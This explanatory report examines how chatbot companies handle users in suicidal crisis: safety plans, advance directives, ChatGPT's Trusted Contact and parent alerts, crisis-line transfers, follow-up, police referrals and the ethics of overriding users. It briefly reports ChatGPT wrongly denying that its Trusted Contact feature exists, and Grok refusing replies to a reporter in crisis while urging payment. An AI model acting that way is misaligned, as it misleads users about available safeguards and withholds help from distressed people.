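Paterson, Elliott and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence that implementation intentions reduce self‐harm in the community*, found no overall difference after three months among 469 people, despite the title. The result depended partly on how strongly participants intended to avoid self-harm and on their mental imagery. This makes sense because an if-then plan helps people carry out an intention but can't give them one. In a suicidal crisis, a person may lose the intention to avoid self-harm.

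Safety plans seem to work better than help sheets, but this may be partly because a safety plan usually involves a clinician, other people and removing dangerous items from the home, while a help sheet is mostly done alone. The strongest result for safety plans also comes from a study without random assignment, and weaker study designs often make benefits look larger.

A chatbot could carry out part of an if-then plan. A user might write in advance, "If I start talking about saying goodbye to people, tell me to go to my brother's room." The chatbot would then watch for the warning sign and supply the response, so the user wouldn't have to remember either. None of these trials tested anything like this, and it would work only if the chatbot recognized the sign.

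### Advance directives and joint crisis plans

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person states while well which treatments they would want or refuse in a later mental health crisis, and sometimes who should decide for them. A joint crisis plan is similar, but the patient negotiates it with the clinical team, usually with an outside facilitator. Clinicians have to act on either document, so the patient doesn't need to argue for it during an episode.

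The main trials measured how often patients were admitted or treated compulsorily. In a 2004 English trial by Claire Henderson and colleagues, this happened to 13% of 80 patients with joint crisis plans and 27% of 80 without them. In 2013, Graham Thornicroft and colleagues published a much larger trial, with 569 patients, that found almost no difference (18% against 20%). They noted that some clinical teams had not carried out the planning properly. In a 2022 French trial by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues, people who had experienced mental illness helped patients write directives. Of the patients in that group, 27% were admitted compulsorily, compared with 40% of the control group.

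These results suggest that a decision made in advance can change what professionals do later if they take it seriously. They provide less evidence about suicide. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions* found three studies in which planning with a facilitator reduced suicidal thoughts, but two others found no significant difference in self-harm between people who had planned and those who hadn't.

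#### Should the earlier decision win?

People disagree most about self-binding directives, in which someone asks clinicians to treat them in a future episode even if they object at the time. These are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he listened to the Sirens. Dutch law provides for them. But in England, clinicians can override most advance refusals of psychiatric treatment once they detain someone under the Mental Health Act, so these refusals often carry less weight than people expect.

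The best argument for binding directives is that some people know from experience how an episode changes their thinking. Tania Gergel and colleagues analyzed a 2017 British survey in which 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder endorsed self-binding directives. Most of those in favor said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. For them, a doctor who honors a refusal made during an episode is acting on that distorted thinking.

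Opponents of binding directives reply that people can also change their minds for good reasons. The treatment may have had side effects they didn't foresee, or a relative may have pressed them to sign. If the person still has decision-making capacity, enforcing the directive amounts to overruling a competent adult. Both sides could probably accept a directive that applies only after an independent assessor finds that the person lacks capacity, but they still disagree about how sure the assessor has to be.

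That solution is hard to transfer to a chatbot. A manic episode can last for weeks, which gives a doctor time to examine the patient, but a suicidal crisis may be over in minutes, and the company sees only text. The experiments on stress also give no reason to assume that every distressed user has lost capacity. So far, users have been able to cancel their chatbot precommitments.

### A five-minute plan from Claude's banner

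Claude's crisis banner can link to a Koko tool that guides the user through making a plan, one step at a time. Anthropic says this takes about five minutes. The tool is free, needs no account and is available in nine languages, with more to come. A user can also fill in the plan while waiting for a helpline to answer.

Showing one step at a time suits a distressed user, but the link arrives during a crisis, and Anthropic advises users to make the plan when they are steadier. Users who follow that advice have to remember the tool later. Anthropic could help by having Claude mention the plan again in a calmer conversation, perhaps the next day, although Claude would then have to keep some record of the crisis.

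Privacy creates a second gap. Koko can't see the user's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic sends it nothing, which will reassure many people. But the link doesn't send the plan back to Claude either. If someone's plan says to call their cousin Ana, three weeks later Claude won't have her name unless the user mentions her, and will have to start again with general suggestions. Claude could ask whether the user has a safety plan and invite them to paste it in. That would preserve Koko's anonymity and let the user decide what to share.

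There is little direct evidence on plans that people make alone online. *Digital Suicide Safety Plans* (Rainbow, 2025), a doctoral thesis on Australians who sought help online, found that people who used safety plans reported fewer suicidal thoughts and better coping over three months. People often seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. Rainbow also found that few online help-seekers knew about safety planning, which is a decent argument for putting a link where millions of people might see it. But a five-minute plan without a clinician or follow-up calls is closer to Keyworth's online help sheet than to the program in veterans' hospitals, so companies shouldn't expect a 45% reduction from it.

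### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact asks less of the user during a crisis, because OpenAI's software and staff put the earlier decision into effect. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on May 7, describes the process:

1. The user opens ChatGPT's settings and names one adult.
2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept it. Until they do, the feature is inactive.
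3. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If they detect it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers see a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short alert.

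The alert gives only the general reason for concern, without quotations or transcripts, and asks the contact to check in. It also links to advice on handling a sensitive conversation. The sample alert in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, and that they should call emergency services or a helpline if they fear immediate danger. This help page mentions only suicide as a trigger, whereas the May announcement referred to self-harm more broadly, so it is unclear whether self-harm without suicidal intent still leads to an alert.

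OpenAI promises that a conversation won't go to human review for this purpose unless the user has seen the warning in step 4. A user who trusts that promise doesn't have to wonder whether ChatGPT has secretly contacted their chosen contact. The warning may also be the most useful part of the process, because it comes before the review and points to one person the user has already chosen, which is far easier to act on than a list of helplines. If the user does nothing, the review still goes ahead.

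#### People have to know it exists

Trusted Contact protects only users who set it up, and in September 2026 NPR had trouble finding any sign of it. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, her editor and several other ChatGPT users had never received a notice about it. Her colleague Megan Lim then opened a new account, and the app prompted her to pick a voice but didn't mention a contact. When Lim asked about the feature, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee insisted.

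OpenAI told NPR that adoption of the feature was good but gave no numbers. A spokesperson also said that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when someone is typing about suicidal thoughts and severe distress. By then the best time for precommitment has passed, and the user must decide whether to accept while in distress. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. NPR compared this to listing an emergency contact at a doctor's office.

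Enrollment probably matters more than any other step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of users at serious risk have an active contact, the software flags 90% of their crises, reviewers approve 90% of those alerts, and 60% of contacts reach the user in time. The contact would then help in about 5% of crises. That figure would rise to only 8% if every contact reached the user in time, but to 49% if every user had a contact.

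However, higher enrollment would make the one-hour target harder to meet. If 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users signed up, and the detector had the sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.999 used in the earlier example, it would flag about 21,000 of them a week. Reviewers would handle roughly 130 cases an hour, day and night. At a specificity of 0.98, they would face more than 1,100 an hour. OpenAI could hire more reviewers, or it could flag only the clearest cases and miss more people.

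#### Asking someone when you feel like a burden

Some people at risk helped shape the case for this kind of feature. Ursula Whiteside's organization runs peer support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts, and in 2026 it held focus groups with them about chatbots. Participants wanted to choose, while they were thinking clearly, someone they could turn to when suicidal thoughts became overwhelming. Whiteside tried Trusted Contact and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset.

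Her participants already knew how much other people could help. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to sign up. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Lockman doubts that a chatbot can overcome these beliefs, or replace a clinician who helps a patient decide whom to choose. But she sees the feature as another chance for human support.

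The invitation could make the problem worse for some users. They have to ask for a favor, and OpenAI tells them if the person declines or doesn't respond within a week. The contact may only have overlooked an email, but a user who already feels unwanted could easily take the silence as confirmation. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* recommends talking to the person first and offers sample sentences. That is good advice, but the user then has to start with the kind of conversation they may be trying to avoid.

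Rottenberg kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, so she might also have hesitated to sign up for a safeguard. But she also used ChatGPT for everyday tasks, and if the app had asked every new user for an emergency contact, she might have entered her mother's name without having to disclose anything. Nobody can know whether she would have entered it or later removed it.

#### An hour, and no coverage for voice

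Even a prompt review can be too slow for a ten-minute crisis like those that many of Deisenhammer's patients recalled. If the review takes 50 minutes and the contact sees the message 20 minutes later, more than an hour passes before the contact can call. OpenAI recommends adding the contact's phone number but requires only an email address, and many people leave email unread overnight. OpenAI says that the feature is not an emergency service and that users shouldn't rely on it alone. The feature is much better suited to a crisis that builds over an evening or several weeks, as in the months when Rottenberg was confiding in ChatGPT.

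Another weak point is that each account can have only one contact, so an alert can fail because that person is asleep or on a plane. A second contact would help, although the user would then have to tell a second person.

In September, Trusted Contact did not work in ChatGPT's voice mode, and OpenAI told NPR that it was working on this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no change to the feature from then until October 30, and the entries for November 10 to 13 in *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a partly Filipino edition of the notes, list none either. Those entries report that voice use has almost doubled since July, so the gap may now affect more people. The monitoring software might be able to cover speech, since the voice model that OpenAI introduced in July shows its spoken replies as text in the chat.

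#### Removing the contact

A user can remove the contact in the settings at any time, even during a crisis. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if someone does this after seeing the warning but before the reviewers have finished. The contact receives a brief notice of the removal, which might prompt a worried friend to call or might look like a routine change. Users who only want to correct a phone number have to remove the contact and send a new invitation, which leaves them without a contact until the person accepts again.

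Contacts who want to leave have a slower route. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* tells people who have already accepted to write to customer support, and says removal can take up to a week. During that time, an alert could go to someone who no longer wants the role, while the user believes the contact is still willing to help.

OpenAI could make the user's decision harder to reverse by waiting a day before removing a contact. British betting sites already have to wait at least 24 hours before they raise a customer's deposit limit. But a delay would be dangerous for a user whose contact is a partner who has become abusive, because an alert would tell that partner the user is vulnerable. The delay might also discourage people from signing up. A safer change would be to let users remove a contact immediately and, if they do so just after a warning, ask whether they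 would like to name someone else.

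## Bringing in other people when the user does not ask

Trusted Contact alerts someone the user picked in advance, but most users haven't picked anyone. A company that still wants to involve another person has four main ways to do it, which the table lists in order from the most user control to the least.

| Route | What triggers it | Who decides | What the other person learns | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
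| Live transfer to a crisis counselor | Signs of suicide risk in the current conversation | Software, though the user can hang up | Whatever the chatbot passes on, possibly nothing | Seconds, plus any queue |
| Follow-up message or call | An earlier crisis or suicide attempt | The service | What the service already had on record | Hours to months |
| Alert to a parent | Signs of serious danger on a linked teen account | Software, then reviewers | The kind of concern, without a transcript | Up to several hours |
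| Emergency services or police | Imminent danger to the user or someone else | A crisis counselor or company staff | Identity, location and reason, sometimes the messages | Minutes to days |

### Live transfers

In a live transfer, the service that detects the danger connects the person to a counselor and stays connected until the counselor answers. Crisis workers call this a warm handoff; the term in a University of Chicago report on 988 is "attended transfer." A live transfer would spare a distressed user from choosing a helpline and starting the call. If the chatbot also passed on a short summary with the user's permission, the user wouldn't have to explain everything twice.

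dial3d's *Crisis line protocol* describes the company's voice agent for healthcare facilities, which uses a classifier to check every turn of the conversation. When the classifier detects suicidal statements or signs of an overdose, the agent slows its speech, acknowledges what the patient said and transfers the call to a crisis-trained clinician, or to 988 after hours. The company says the protocol starts within a second. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and it gives no figures on how many patients stay on the line.

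No major consumer chatbot appears to do the same. Claude's banner offers a chat with a trained professional, but the user has to start the chat. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to call, text or chat with a crisis counselor themselves. In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT, and planning one-click access to emergency services. Either would save steps, but the user would still have to initiate contact.

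How much a transfer would help depends partly on how well crisis lines work. A 2026 scoping review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, and suicidal distress fell after the call in all of them. However, people tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. Another review, *Crisis Lines*, found that the evidence for the lines' effectiveness was weak.

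Those callers had also chosen to call, and even some people who choose to call turn down the next connection. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 646 calls to the US Veterans Crisis Line during one week in 2010, in which 16% ended with the problem unresolved or the caller declining a referral. If a chatbot transfers people who did not ask for it, they might hang up more often. The most common reason Koko's reluctant users gave for not calling was "I just want to chat," so a transfer to a text chat with a counselor would probably lose fewer people than a phone call.

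Crisis lines would also need many more counselors. OpenAI estimates that about 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a tenth of them accepted a transfer, helplines around the world would receive 135,000 extra contacts a week from ChatGPT alone. A transfer that ends in a long queue could be worse than no transfer, because the user has just accepted help and nobody has answered.

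### Following up afterward

Follow-up means the service initiates contact with the person after the immediate crisis. The idea goes back to the psychiatrist Jerome Motto, who wrote to people who had left a psychiatric hospital and refused further treatment. *One Size Does Not Fit All* describes his randomized trial, in which patients who received short letters of concern over five years had fewer suicides than patients who received none. The trial is especially relevant to chatbot users who don't ask for help, since Motto's patients had refused it.

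Later trials of "caring contacts", which now include postcards, emails and texts, have had mixed results. In a trial with suicidal US military personnel, those who received caring text messages were less likely to report any suicidal thoughts over the following year, and fewer of them attempted suicide. But the trial found no effect on its main outcomes, which included the severity of current suicidal thoughts.

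Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, reviewed 36 randomized trials with 9,552 adults. The interventions ranged from postcards and phone calls to short courses of therapy. Across the 23 trials they pooled, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with the interventions (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). If 15 in 100 people would otherwise have made another attempt, that would reduce the number to about 11.

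Pooled results showed no clear effect on repeat self-harm (four trials) or on whether people reached mental health services (six trials), but the estimates were so imprecise that a large benefit or some harm remains possible. Most of the trials also had at least some risk of bias. The pooled results include therapy, so they can't show what a text message would achieve alone.

More intensive follow-up may help more. *Active contact and follow-up interventions to prevent repeat suicide attempts during high-risk periods* pooled two trials with 984 patients whom emergency departments had treated after suicidal behavior. Patients who received the follow-up were about half as likely to make another attempt within six months (relative risk 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.76). In one trial, case managers kept in regular contact with patients, encouraged them to continue treatment and coordinated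 their care, which no chatbot company has staff to do.

The speed of follow-up also matters. *Toward mHealth Brief Contact Interventions in Suicide Prevention* cites research in which 47% of fatal repeat attempts happened before the patient's first scheduled follow-up appointment. A chatbot could send a message the next morning at almost no cost, well before most clinics could offer an appointment.

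The people in most danger may be the hardest to reach. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers to a suicide prevention hotline in China* followed 2,000 young callers for a year. The researchers could not reach 344 of them (17.2%), and these callers were more likely to have reported high suicidal intent. Of the 1,656 they reached, 278 (16.8%) had carried out a suicidal act.

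The major consumer chatbots also don't seem to follow up with users after a crisis. OpenAI's safety summaries can make ChatGPT more careful when a user returns, but someone who never opens the app again gets no message. The closest example is the message Koko's app sent during its trial to ask whether users had tried a crisis service.

A chatbot's message might not work as Motto's letters did, because part of the letters' value may have been that a person had thought of the patient. A notification can also reveal a crisis to anyone who glances at the phone. A company that profits from use has a reason to bring people back, so it should use the message to ask whether the user is safe and has talked to someone, without reopening the earlier conversation.

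### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parent alerts for linked teen accounts in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers must first identify a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating. The parent then gets an email, text message or push notification with a brief description of the type of concern and links to support. The alert never includes the conversation. OpenAI also notifies parents if it deactivates the teen's account over violence, an addition Moon (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

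The teen doesn't have to ask for help, but must have already agreed to link their account to a parent's. The teen can unlink it at any time, though OpenAI then tells the parent. Axios suggested that persuading teenagers to link their accounts could be even harder than keeping children off services they aren't old enough for. Teenagers who register as adults have no parental alerts unless OpenAI notices that they are minors. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's repeated tests over many days, adult accounts never switched to the teen version, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13.

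The same tests raise doubts about whether the system detects acute crises. The only accounts that triggered alerts had weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, and the Institute infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager says. If that is right, and the activation delay that OpenAI describes doesn't explain the missing alerts, the system is better at detecting prolonged distress than a sudden crisis.

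The count in the title of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) isn't a failure rate unless all 450 prompts warranted an alert. Parents who were alerted to every sad remark would soon stop checking the alerts.

Even a correct alert can arrive late. When ChatGPT's parental controls launched, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that notifications were likely to come hours after a worrying conversation. OpenAI warns that the notifications do not provide real-time monitoring.

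#### If the parent doesn't answer

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) said the company was still working out when to contact police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. More than a year later, OpenAI's help page tells parents to call emergency services themselves if they fear immediate danger, but describes no next step if a parent is asleep or has lost their phone. A teenager can link to only one parent, so there is no second person to try. It is unclear whether OpenAI has a backup plan that it hasn't described.

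Without involving the police, a chatbot company could at least require the parent to confirm that they have seen the alert, and ask families to name a second adult when they link accounts.

#### If the parent is the problem

Some teenagers are in distress because of what happens at home. A parental alert that mentions only "self-harm" keeps the details private, but it could still provoke an angry or violent parent, and the teenager can't direct it to an aunt or a school counselor instead. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring a way for teenagers to name a trusted emergency contact, with parental oversight, but its Trusted Contact feature is still only for adults.

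Reviewers could hold back an alert to parents if the conversation suggests abuse, but OpenAI's help page has no rule for this. Such a rule would be hard to apply. A teenager who calls their parents monsters may have been assaulted or may be angry that they took away a phone. A reviewer who guesses wrong either puts an abused teenager in danger by alerting the parents or leaves a suicidal one without help.

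#### What other companies do

In March 2025, Character.AI introduced parental controls that Axios called similar to OpenAI's. It is unclear whether they alert parents to a crisis, though this matters less now that the company has ended open-ended chat for under-18s. It is also unclear whether Meta's or Google's chatbots send parents such alerts. Families who rely on ChatGPT's notifications may not get them from another app.

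### Emergency services without the person's agreement

A call to emergency services is the most forceful step a crisis line can take. The 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026) says a person may be at imminent risk if they want and intend to die and are capable of acting on it. An intervention is involuntary if the person hasn't agreed to it or is medically unable to agree, and staff believe the person has already begun an attempt or is likely to suffer a life-threatening injury without the intervention.

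The *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024* requires counselors to request emergency services, with or without the person's consent, if someone at imminent risk won't or can't act to stay safe, or if an attempt is in progress. When someone else calls about a person at risk, counselors must start with the least invasive and most collaborative options, and centers must try to reach the person directly.

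#### How often it happens

*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline …* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) analyzed reports on 491 calls that counselors at eight centers had judged to involve imminent risk. On 76.4% of the calls, the counselor got the caller to collaborate on staying safe. On 24.6%, or about 121 calls, the counselor sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration. The shares total 101%, so a few calls must have involved both.

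Counselors sent an ambulance or the police with the caller's collaboration on 19.1% of these calls, according to slides on the National Academies website. Other callers got rid of the means of suicide, brought in another person, made a safety plan or agreed to a follow-up call. More than half of these very dangerous calls therefore ended without anyone sending emergency services.

Newer figures are similar. The *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) from Vibrant, the nonprofit that administers 988, covers nearly 2 million calls, according to CBS News. Around 2% of them led to a dispatch of emergency services, voluntary or not, which would be roughly 40,000. Among callers whom counselors considered at imminent risk, a quarter received a voluntary dispatch and another quarter an involuntary one. Not all centers reported data, and a more precise definition of imminent risk might change the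 numbers.

If dispatches across all calls were split as evenly between callers who agreed and callers who didn't, about 1% of callers had emergency services sent without their agreement. Koko told its users that helplines sent emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases, which now looks a little too reassuring. These figures don't show how many lives the dispatches saved or how many people they hurt.

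#### The objections

Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by and for transgender people, does not send emergency services without a caller's consent. It argues that police can endanger the people they are supposed to help, and that callers won't speak openly if they fear a visit. Many of Koko's reluctant users had the same fear.

Involving the police can put a distressed user's life at risk. In 2019, police in Walnut Creek, California, shot and killed Miles Hall, a 23-year-old in a mental health crisis, after relatives had called 911. His family later campaigned for crisis responses that don't rely on police. Hall's case involved no helpline or chatbot, but the officers a helpline sends may be no better prepared.

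In 2011, the lifeline called such dispatches "active rescue", but it has since dropped the term. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, an activist and former crisis line director, told Mad in America, an online magazine critical of psychiatry, that the new policy works much like the old one. "The assumption that force is needed remains embedded in this document," she said.

Vibrant's 2022 statement on why 988 may involve the police acknowledges these critics' concerns about the impact of involuntary hospitalization and the "questionable efficacy" of a police response to suicide. It defends dispatch as a last resort, partly because research suggests that people usually remain ambivalent about dying. Vibrant wants counselors to first try a safety plan, a mobile crisis team, or the person's family or clinicians. The 988 Lifeline's 2024 update likewise presents emergency services as a way to protect people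 who have already acted on suicidal thoughts or are about to.

Ambivalence is a good reason to interrupt a suicide attempt, but it doesn't show that police should do it. It is harder to know how many people stay silent because they fear a dispatch, because a crisis line can count the visits it requests but not the people who never called.

A parent or friend can sometimes make sending emergency services unnecessary. *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, by Gould, Lake and colleagues, covers 172 calls from people worried about someone at imminent risk, usually a relative or friend. According to the National Academies slides, the steps counselors arrange with these callers can supplement emergency services and sometimes replace them. An alert to a parent could therefore include a note that 988 takes calls from worried relatives, and a button to call.

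### What chatbot companies report to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies law enforcement when conversations show an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. But as of August 2026, the company still had a policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese news report.

OpenAI's automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. Staff pass the most serious cases to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and mental health experts advise on the difficult ones. OpenAI can refer a user even if the user has not stated all three of a target, a method and a time.

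OpenAI came under pressure over a case it had not referred. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without telling the police. Canadian police say that in February 2026 the 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, notes that OpenAI later found a second account. The ban had not stopped her from opening it, and without a referral, nobody outside the company knew about the case.

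OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the authorities from July through September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI didn't say which countries received them, how many led to charges or how many were mistaken. Regular safety reports are due to start in early 2027, but OpenAI hasn't committed to including those numbers.

In Florida, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he planned to wait for his ex-girlfriend outside her gym with flowers and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself. According to Huxiu, the FBI passed OpenAI's report about him to the local sheriff about six days before his arrest. Detectives compared the chat log with texts he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years of probation.

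A Brazilian case is less clear. Rijo describes a farmer whom police accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't tell whether he was planning something on his own or following the chatbot's lead.

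Anthropic has also reported a user. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

People in crisis can be a danger to both themselves and others. The Florida analyst threatened suicide as well as murder, and he fell under OpenAI's referral policy because of the threat to his ex-girlfriend. If he had written only about shooting himself, the company would not have contacted the police. Police may also be the first to reach a person with paranoid delusions who talks about fighting off imagined attackers, even though that person mainly needs a doctor.

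### Finding the person, and finding a reviewer

Sending help to a user requires an address, which a chatbot company often doesn't have. An internet connection may reveal a user's city but not their apartment, and some users hide even the city. Crisis services have the same difficulty. In *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, a study of helpline staff, workers could alert emergency services only if the young person had shared their details. Some workers felt uneasy about calling the police at all, and when a caller refused, staff had to stay calm and continue the conversation.

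A chatbot can also send people to a helpline in the wrong country. When The Verge tested several products, Character.AI, Claude and DeepSeek pointed the reporter to US crisis lines, though some added international numbers or asked for a location. Grok gave a useful answer once it had the location, but it sometimes refused to reply and urged the reporter to pay for higher usage limits. Asking which country the user is in takes one short question, and it would be better to ask before showing a number.

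The right helpline may be closed. A Lebanese line in the 2026 scoping review operates 18.5 hours a day, so a chatbot that recommends it has to check the local time and offer another option when the line is closed. Safeguards can also be missing in voice conversations. Hepburn, who hosts the podcast CrisisTalk, found that ChatGPT offered mental health resources in text but not in voice. OpenAI has since replaced the model she tested, GPT-4o, but companies still need to test safeguards in both text and voice.

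Human review is the main protection against mistaken alerts. With the sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.999 from the earlier example, a detector covering ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would flag about 2.1 million of them a week. If each flagged conversation took ten minutes to read, the review would require almost 9,000 full-time reviewers. If a company skipped the review and sent help to everyone flagged, about 900,000 people a week would get a visit by mistake.

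The California bill would make human review compulsory for companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough to include ChatGPT. As introduced in April 2026, it would require a warning with 988's contact details the first time a user credibly expresses an intent to harm themselves or others. If the user did so again within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had read the conversation and chosen whether to end the pause, suspend the account, or notify a contact or the authorities.

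Supporters hope the pause will interrupt rumination and push people toward human help. It would bring in a person the user hadn't asked for, but the committee's summary lists no deadline for the review. If the moderator took six hours, the user would spend that time with a notice and a link to 988, again deciding alone whether to use the link.

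## When a provider may, or must, act without the user's consent

In a crisis, a company can change what its own chatbot writes without the user's permission. It can ask about suicide, drop a playful persona or leave out a dangerous detail, and a user who dislikes the result can leave. Consent matters much more when the company shares information from the conversation or has someone sent to the user's home, because it is then interfering with the user's privacy or freedom, often against the wishes of an adult who would normally have the final say.

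### Capacity for one choice at one time

Adults with decision-making capacity can normally refuse help, even for bad reasons. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires doctors and carers to assume that an adult has capacity until they can show otherwise, and an unwise choice is not enough to show that the adult lacks it.

Capacity also applies to a particular choice at a particular time. A woman who has been drinking and wants to die may be unable to weigh whether to go on living, yet able to explain that her husband must not find out because he hits her. Ignoring her wish to be left alone that night may be justified, but ignoring what she says about her husband could get her hurt. By noon the next day she may be able to make both decisions, so a permanent note on her account that she lacks capacity could already be wrong.

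The experiments on stress suggest that distress does not prove incapacity either. Someone can be desperately unhappy and still understand what would happen if the provider alerted their sister.

### A settled wish or a passing impairment

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time for a warning. Mill thought a bystander could seize them without violating their liberty, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If a fall was possible but not certain, he thought the bystander should only warn them, unless the person was a child, delirious or in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevented them from reflecting.

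Philosophers call it soft paternalism to protect people from choices they haven't really made. Hard paternalism, which means overriding a choice someone made with a clear head, is much harder to defend.

Unlike Mill's walker, a suicidal person may want to die at that moment. The case for stopping them depends on Mill's exception for people who can't reflect, and on evidence that the wish to die often passes. Most people stopped by a barrier at one bridge apparently did not go to another. Rottenberg told ChatGPT that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her healing, so by her own account she wanted to get better. Helping her against her wishes on a bad night would have served that goal.

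Other wishes to die are more settled. Someone with a progressive illness, in a country where assisted dying is legal, might calmly ask a chatbot about the law for several weeks. Alerting their family could override a decision that is properly theirs. But depression can also sustain a wish to die for months by distorting a person's thinking, so a company can't tell from duration alone whether a wish is settled or a result of depression. This is a good reason to ask users in advance what they would want, as Trusted Contact does.

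### The least intrusive step that would work

A common rule in medical ethics is to use the least intrusive step that would work. For a chatbot, the steps might be, from least to most intrusive, a direct question, a banner, an offer to connect the user with a counselor, an alert to someone the user knows, and a call to emergency services.

The step also has to work. A seventh banner intrudes less than a phone call to a friend, but it will probably fail if the user has closed the first six. A company can try several gentle steps during a crisis that builds over an evening, but it may have time for only one if the user says an attempt has begun.

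Asking permission takes only one message. Counselors on the US crisis lifeline secured the caller's collaboration on about three-quarters of the calls they judged most dangerous, which suggests that many people who seem to need an override would agree to some form of help if asked. If the user refuses and the company still intends to act, it should normally tell them first, so they can correct a mistake ("that's a character in my novel") or explain why the chosen contact isn't safe. But the user might close the app in response, which makes a warning risky when the danger is immediate.

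The rule also limits what the company discloses. A friend needs to know that the user may be in danger, but not what the user wrote about their marriage.

### The case against overriding users

As Trans Lifeline argues, people who fear a police visit may not speak openly about suicide. A chatbot user with the same fear could easily learn which words to avoid, and the company could then not offer even a banner. In 2017 Dainius Pūras, then the United Nations special rapporteur on the right to health, similarly said that involuntary psychiatric treatment causes mistrust and leaves many people afraid to seek help from mainstream services.

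Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. In the Pittsburgh area, Black people were 13.5% of the population but 28% of those whom doctors evaluated for involuntary hospitalization. These figures alone can't show how much of the gap comes from differences in need and how much from who gets reported. But a detector trained on records of past interventions could reproduce the gap.

A doctor who doubts a patient's capacity can ask the patient to explain the choice in their own words and watch how they answer. A company has only typed text, which may come from someone who is joking, writing fiction or using a shared account. The categories that researchers use to sort such text were not designed to measure capacity. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues defined six kinds of mental health crisis to test chatbot replies, but they caution that these categories are not diagnoses, and they do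 not claim that the categories predict what will happen to a person.

The company's own interests can also distort its judgment. If families can sue over a missed crisis but almost nobody sues over an unnecessary alert, the company is safer sending more alerts. Doctors under similar pressure sometimes overtreat patients, which is called defensive medicine.

These objections apply much more strongly to a police visit or forced hospitalization than to a simple question, and the more forceful steps may not help even when the danger is real.

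### When doctors disagree about hospitalization

Some of the best evidence on overriding people's wishes in a crisis comes from psychiatric hospitals. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studies involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Simply comparing hospitalized patients with those who went home would be misleading, because doctors try to admit the people in most danger.

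The researchers instead used a natural experiment. When emergency doctors in the county finish with a patient, they take the most urgent case on the waiting list, so chance largely determines which doctor a patient sees. Doctors at the 5th percentile of admission rates hospitalized 64% of the people they evaluated, while those at the 95th hospitalized 93%. Two similar patients arriving during the same shift could therefore have different chances of being hospitalized.

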